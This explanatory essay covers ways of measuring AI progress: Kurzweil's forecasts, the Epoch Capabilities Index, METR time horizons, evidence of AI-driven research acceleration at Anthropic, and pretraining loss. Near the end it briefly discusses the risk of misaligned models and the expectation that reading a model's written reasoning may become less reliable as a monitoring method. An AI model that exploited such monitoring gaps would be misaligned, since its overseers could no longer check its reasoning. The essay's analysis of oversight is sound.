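"Human-level AI" can also mean a system that does nearly all the intellectual work of skilled people, which is a harder standard. AI is ahead of schedule in mathematics, where it solved many problems in 2026, but it is less dependable over long stretches of work. In spring 2026, the best model METR had measured completed three-hour software tasks in four out of five attempts, and many jobs consist of projects that last for months. It would be fair to count the prediction as correct if, by the end of 2029, AI can take over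 most such jobs with no more supervision than a new colleague needs.

That date no longer looks eccentric. Half the volunteers in Epoch AI's forecasting survey expected even more by 2030, and Kurzweil's timetable has been more accurate than the median AI researcher's on famous mathematical problems.

Kurzweil has said that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his vision will still be essentially correct. That is reasonable if he is being compared with people who expected it to take centuries. It is also a reason to score forecasts by how far they were from the actual date, and to compare them with rival forecasts, rather than let forecasters loosen the criteria afterwards.

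Kurzweil predicted that the singularity, by which he means a profound and lasting break in human capability, would come in 2045. He based the date on hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* he calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that a trillion dollars' worth of computing would have a billion times the power of all human brains. Today $1,000 worth of AI chip does very roughly 10^14 calculations per second, a trillionth of what he projected for that price. If performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, closing the gap would take 69 years, until about 2095.

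A break could still come by 2045, because AI may need far less hardware than that to transform an economy, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount it needs. Nordhaus's threshold of growth above 20 percent a year would be a usable test if growth stayed there for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only an 11 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have an effect on the scale of the rise of humans, though experts have often underestimated AI.

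### How much a score can prove

Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance. When a reader asked what chance would score, the reply was that this was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied to have a base rate. Nobody seems to have asked a group of people in 1999 to forecast the same 172 statements. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's record as one of five case studies.

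The nearest substitute is Luu's essay, in which one person graded many forecasters. Kurzweil scored 7 percent on a list of predictions from Wikipedia, compared with 3 percent for the futurist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for the futurist Patrick Dixon. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about his own industry, scored 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by making cautious bets against other people's bold claims. Since a forecaster can get a perfect score by being cautious, accuracy means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were.

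Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public computer network is his most admired success, but it was easier to make than it sounds. IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

For the same reason, most of the predictions hardly test the law of accelerating returns. Anyone who expected computers to improve at a steady rate would also have forecast lighter laptops, wireless connections and electronic books. If all of Kurzweil's grades for 2009 were fair, they would show that he understood the computer industry, but not that its growth rate was rising. The poor score for 2019 is equally weak evidence against the law, since much of the shortfall comes from products that few people wanted.

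The clearest test of these predictions is the pair about computing per dollar. They required performance per dollar to grow about 3,300-fold, or 125 percent a year, from a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009 to 20 million billion for $6,000 in 2019. Steady growth at the pace of the 1990s would have fallen well short, so the forecast depended on acceleration, and it missed by a factor of at least 40. If a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil in 2029, he will deserve great credit for the date, but the computer will probably run in a data centre that cost billions of dollars, on chips whose performance per dollar grew at less than half the rate he expected.

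## AI capability indices and time horizons

A processor's speed in calculations per second gives little idea of what the software running on it can do. AI researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, so tracking AI progress for longer requires combining many of them or finding another unit.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

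When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it solved 92 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1 percent of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Progress would seem to have stopped in 2023 to someone who followed only GSM8K. Scores on OTIS Mock AIME had reached only 7 percent by April 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo, but rose to 73 percent by December with o1 and about 90 percent by August 2025 with GPT-5.

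These scores come from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once the leading models all score close to 100 percent, a benchmark can't distinguish between them. Clever design helps only a little. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of similar difficulty give precise measurements, but only for models near that level. Spreading the same number of questions over many levels makes the test work for more models, but the results are noisier because few questions suit any one model.

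### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles item response theory, a way of comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases relative to difficulty. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

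The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose there are two tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and three models that each take one or both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

The natural logarithm of the odds is 1 for a score of 73 percent and −1 for 27 percent. Dividing by the slope puts B 10 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 20 points harder. A is 10 points below the easy test, and so 20 below B. C is 10 points above the hard test, and so 20 above B. A and C are therefore 40 points apart, which can be calculated only because B took both tests.

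Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty in the example would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This makes the ECI an interval scale at best, so a model at 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 150. With real data, Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together and gives each model a 90 percent range. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent carry little information.

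Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and how much a ten-point gain raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Its odds of success rise about twofold on WeirdML and eightfold on ARC-AGI.

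The formula also shows why the index needs a steady supply of new tests. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, beating the previous record of 169. The expected ARC-AGI scores at those two levels are 99.8 and 99.3 percent, so ARC-AGI barely distinguishes the two models.

A single score per model also hides differences in what models do well. In the data behind *Interpreting ECI*, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, has an ECI of 104 and solves 66 percent of GSM8K, while Llama 2-13B has an ECI of 105 and solves 34 percent. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead of one, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI. Four scores describe a model better, but combining them into a single pace of progress requires choosing how to weight them.

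### Time horizons

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which measures AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. METR found that this time was a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but rarely at tasks that took over four hours.

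The procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

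Here t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is half an hour. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability.

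An AI's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, though people often mistake it for the length of time the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than the human did. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The humans being timed are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often need less time. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

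The doubling time has shortened as METR and others have re-estimated it.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The middle rows come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. An earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, found growth of about 10-fold a year but expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, would by then take up so much of the computing budget that companies could no longer expand this training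 quickly. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### The trouble with long tasks

To measure a horizon of a week, METR needs tasks that take people weeks, and each human attempt costs weeks of a professional's pay. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, the upper confidence limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

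Much of that gain disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. The model could do all but a few of the tasks, and for many of the longest tasks METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

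METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40.

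Long tasks make estimates of AI time horizons less reliable, but they have less effect on estimates of how fast those horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and treated the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line on a logarithmic plot but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time.

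An error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would change the measured doubling time if the error grew with task length. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who finish sooner than a typical expert. Suppose its estimates are right for one-hour tasks but half what they should be for 16-hour tasks. A measured rise from 1 hour to 16 would then be a rise from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 4 months should be 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data that METR has not released.

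### The pace since 2024

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. At the new rate, the best model's expected score rises from 20 to 80 percent in about eleven months on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on one like WeirdML, which fits the observation that benchmarks last one to three years.

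*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported the record of 174. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, so the best public score rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Two record-setting models are too few to estimate a slope reliably, but Epoch AI also judged that the new score was above the trend.

The rate of progress roughly doubled on both measures. Time horizons went from about 1.7 doublings a year to 3.3, and the ECI from about 7 points a year to 14, so a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points in both periods. The agreement between the measures is only partly independent confirmation, because they use similar formulas and both depend heavily on software tasks. Epoch AI notes that the metrics on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, but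 it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule it out.

Anthropic adapted the code for Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, to make its own index, the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests link the internal data to the public data, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. A slope of 29 points a year on the AECI therefore doesn't indicate progress twice as fast as 14 points a year on the ECI.

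In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason no longer holds once the capabilities grow, so the speed of Anthropic's progress bears directly on safety.

The evidence of a faster trend appeared two weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the AECI alone, the figure was 1.9 times.

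The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model larger than its Opus line, and no change of pace before or after. A single jump can look like a lasting increase in pace at first. A company that usually gains 15 points a year but makes a one-off jump of 7 gains 22 points that year, the same as a company whose pace has risen to 22 points a year. After two years, the first company has gained 37 points and the second has gained 44.

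dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with various trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. Some acceleration therefore survives even if the jump was a separate event. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that extra computing power may have produced the jump, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI.

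### What caused it?

METR thinks that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automated research is plausibly one of the reasons. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

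The blogger nostalgebraist offered another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The doubling of the ECI's slope in 2024 reflected a doubling at OpenAI, which led the field at the time for long enough to set its trend. Anthropic's public models show no break that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because coding agents were too weak in 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, and nostalgebraist asks why that shouldn't also explain Anthropic's break a year later.

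The public scores allow a rough check. If the field's pace had stayed at 14 points a year after GPT-5, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 168. If the pace had doubled again in late October 2025, the best score would have been about 182. The actual best score was 174, nearly halfway between the two. The field has sped up since 2025, but by much less than a second doubling.

If reasoning training caused the break, as a simple version of nostalgebraist's account holds, the break should arguably have come earlier in 2025. Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February of that year. It solved 58 percent of the OTIS competition problems with a long allowance for reasoning, compared with 22 percent without. But the amount of reasoning training may matter, and Anthropic may have expanded it only later in the year.

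METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Developers could still have shifted compute from other training to reinforcement learning, although METR did see figures for each kind. The two explanations could both be true, since AI can write the practice tasks that reinforcement learning uses. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, one named it as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest.

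Several kinds of data would help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | If AI is speeding up research | If each company scaled up reinforcement learning once |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope in 2027 | Gets steeper as its models improve | Stays level, or falls once reinforcement learning can take no larger share of compute |
| Companies with weaker coding agents | Speed up later, or less | Speed up whenever they expand reinforcement learning |
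| Compute spent on reinforcement learning | Need not jump before the break | Jumps shortly before the break |
| Pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning | Also speeds up | Continues at its old pace |

For the last row, the natural measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before later training. METR saw internal figures on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so its judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's reading of the public scores. But outsiders can't check the redacted figures, and METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

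The cause of the acceleration matters most for forecasting future progress. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more research work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI caused the acceleration, the first stage is stronger than Davidson had thought. If it didn't, the same effort has been producing more progress than expected, which means the third stage is stronger. Either way the loop looks stronger than before, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second stage, so Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

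### Acceleration without a natural unit

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that none of this can establish whether AI is accelerating, because no interval scale exists for AI capability. On a benchmark for scientific breakthroughs, going from 0 to 1 percent might transform the world, while going from 50 to 51 percent would hardly matter. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, which makes the scores ordinal.

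The objection is right about true capability, and it still applies to the ECI despite the index's formula. Equal steps on the ECI, like equal steps in Elo points, change the log-odds of success by equal amounts, but a rescaled index could fit the same scores and show a different pace.

Some comparisons of pace don't depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the best score rises by 7 points a year until a certain day and by 14 a year afterwards. Any smooth rescaling stretches the steps just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the pace still doubles. A sudden break can therefore appear on every reasonable scale, even though a gradual acceleration may not. But researchers estimate slopes over a year or more, and the stretching can vary over that long a period.

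Comparing the times companies take to move between two fixed levels is safer still. If one company takes twelve months to go from 140 to 150 on an index and another takes six, the second was twice as fast between those levels, and this stays true under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. The comparison can still mislead about research ability, since the faster company may have reached those levels later by copying the other's methods.

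How researchers look for breaks also affects what they find. The acceleration test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a single date on which the pace changed, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. dprkay also worries that scores may have some tendency to form straight lines however capabilities actually progress, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks.

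### Scores and real work

Lewis's doubt matters in practice when the same models do work that no benchmark covers. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can mark the answer.

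Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates how quickly AI is improving at real work as well as how capable it is now, though a few months of data from one company are weak evidence.

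For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. If these grades related to the ECI the way WeirdML scores do, the gap would correspond to 11 ECI points, or more than nine months of progress at the recent pace.

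The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. These are weaknesses of judgement, which a test with checkable answers can easily miss. However, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. One round of tests measures performance at only one point in time, so Epoch AI would have to give later models the same tasks to find out whether performance on real work is improving nearly as fast as the index.

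## Pretraining loss as a gauge of AI progress

Benchmarks, time horizons and hand-graded work all test finished models. Pretraining loss measures a model at an earlier stage, after it has learned to predict enormous amounts of text but before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better predictions.

If AI is speeding up research in general, pretraining should have sped up too, so loss figures are relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration. Companies rarely share these figures, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did so on 4 December.

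### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. This is the formula for a forecaster's surprise, with the natural logarithm in place of the base-2 logarithm. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average loss.

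*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The table uses invented probabilities for two models and treats each word as one token.

| Next token | Model A: probability | Loss | Model B: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 80% | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 5% | 3.00 |
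| Average loss | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |
| Perplexity | | 10 | | 5 |

A perplexity of 10 means that model A was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing a loss by 0.69 converts it to bits, which gives 3.3 bits per token for model A and 2.3 for model B. The models could also be used to compress the text to those sizes, because only the information a model fails to predict has to be stored.

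### When two losses are comparable

Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Computer code is full of closing brackets and repeated names, so a model usually has a lower loss on code than on a novel.

The average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one model's tokenizer cuts the document into 1,200 tokens, its average loss is 1.00. If the other's cuts it into 1,600, its average is 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look further ahead than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes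 this effect, but not the effect of using different texts.

Even one company's figures can have this problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using pretraining loss to measure AI progress. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, the pace at which predictors improve matters most. He also thinks that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, and that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI does.

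OpenAI tested its models on part of its own codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among the people who trained that model, quotes them as calling the codebase their best test because they know it isn't public. A model may have memorised a public text during training, which would lower its loss on that text without making it better at predicting new text.

The losses below are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), except those in the last two rows, which come from the passage Davidmanheim quotes. The values in the other columns are converted from these losses.

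| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Start of the range where he expects further transformative capabilities |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | End of that range |

A rise from 40 to 47 percent could separate GPT-4 from a model that solves famous open problems, because most tokens in a program are easy and a small average gain can come from a large gain on the few hard ones. If the whole 0.15 fall in loss came from one token in ten, the loss on those tokens fell by 1.5, so the newer model gave the right token about 4.5 times the probability. Those could well be the tokens that require understanding what the program does.

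People noticed the link between loss and capabilities after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what will appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

The scale is also hard to interpret near the bottom, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. It must be above zero, since zero would require perfect prediction and nobody could guess every name a programmer chooses. If the minimum is 0.6, OpenAI removed about half of the avoidable loss by going from 0.91 to 0.76, but if it is 0.3, OpenAI removed only about a quarter.

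### The break in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and colleagues left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines, which meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

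At the faster pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months. At the slower one it would take nearly three years.

The figure of seven depends heavily on how one describes the slow period. The fitted line falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, yet GPT-4 was 0.08 below GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz notes that the loss then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's history before 2026 therefore looks more like one large step and a plateau than a gentle slope. Because the old pace is so close to zero, small changes to it have a large effect on the ratio. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of about four to about ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

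Part of the break could be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test text is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code. If OpenAI had simply moved training from prose to programs, its loss on code would have fallen without any general improvement.

If the improvement is real, it could come from larger training runs, better methods, or AI that helps researchers find those methods. It could also mean that OpenAI was catching up. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a wave of pretraining advances, perhaps as soon as 2027.

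Suppose a company's researchers find enough improvements each year to lower its models' pretraining loss by 0.05, but technical problems stop the company from using them for two years. It then solves the problems and, over the next nine months, builds all 2.75 years of improvements into its models. The loss falls by 0.14 in those nine months, or 0.18 a year, after two years of no change. A chart of the loss would show a dramatic break, even though the research continued at the same pace throughout.

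gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model with the code name Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, another five or six months separated Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size, on computing power it had not previously been able to use well. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

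The explanation fits the long plateau well, and it can be tested on the next few models. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to about autumn 2026, when it reached 0.76. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, its pace should drop back towards that figure, and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half instead of five months.

### Anthropic's curve

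A second company's data can help, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the loss curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index.

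Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling, so the same recent pace would look like a sharper change at OpenAI.

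That comparison supports part of gw's argument, because the company without a plateau also has the milder break. It also suggests that a backlog does not fully explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. If reinforcement learning alone had caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pretraining should have continued at the old pace, and it apparently did not.

Anthropic's gains seem more likely to come mainly from better methods or data than from enormous training runs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations each to train, and often far less. The curve can't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

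### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The scores below are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The losses come from OpenAI's data, as reported in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) by the Japanese site oaoage.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
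| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If that ratio held generally, matching o3's 22-point gain through pretraining would require loss to fall by about 0.06, or nearly three years of progress at OpenAI's old pace. Two models are weak evidence for a general ratio, but loss clearly misses much of the improvement.

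Anthropic's own models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, then a researcher at the group Aether, estimated how quickly models improve for reasons other than lower loss. He used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each model's pretrained base in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date.

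Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored 6.9 points a year higher. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov repeated the test on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and got similar results. That weakens Ord's worry about code in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's codebase is a fair test.

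Ivanov says the result may not carry over to the leading companies. Their models have at times improved much faster than this at a fixed loss. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22 points between them took 11 months. Reasoning models arrived during that period, which may have been a one-off gain. The AECI uses a different scale from the ECI, so the comparison with 6.9 points is rough.

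### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break around February 2026, although one would expect benchmark scores to jump if loss fell seven times faster after that month. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a short research note on this mismatch, which Techkoll describes.

They suggest this is because models differ in a second ability, how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a good one gains more from each extra token. This raises benchmark scores but does not lower the loss, which measures only how well the base model predicts text it did not write. For both indices, models can write as much as is useful, so the scores reflect the two abilities combined.

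Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points might come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better prediction. In 2026, 4 might come from reasoning and 10 from prediction. The contribution from prediction would have risen fivefold, while the index rose at the same rate.

The METR researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than their reports. It fits the earlier history, since OpenAI's index scores sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while its pretraining loss hardly moved. Epoch AI also offers support, suggesting that WeirdML may have shown no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. If the hypothesis is right, tests that restrict how much a model can write should show a clearer break in 2026 than the indices do.

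### From a gauge to a limit

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity (a measure derived from loss) and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a new monitoring method to replace reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable as models improve.

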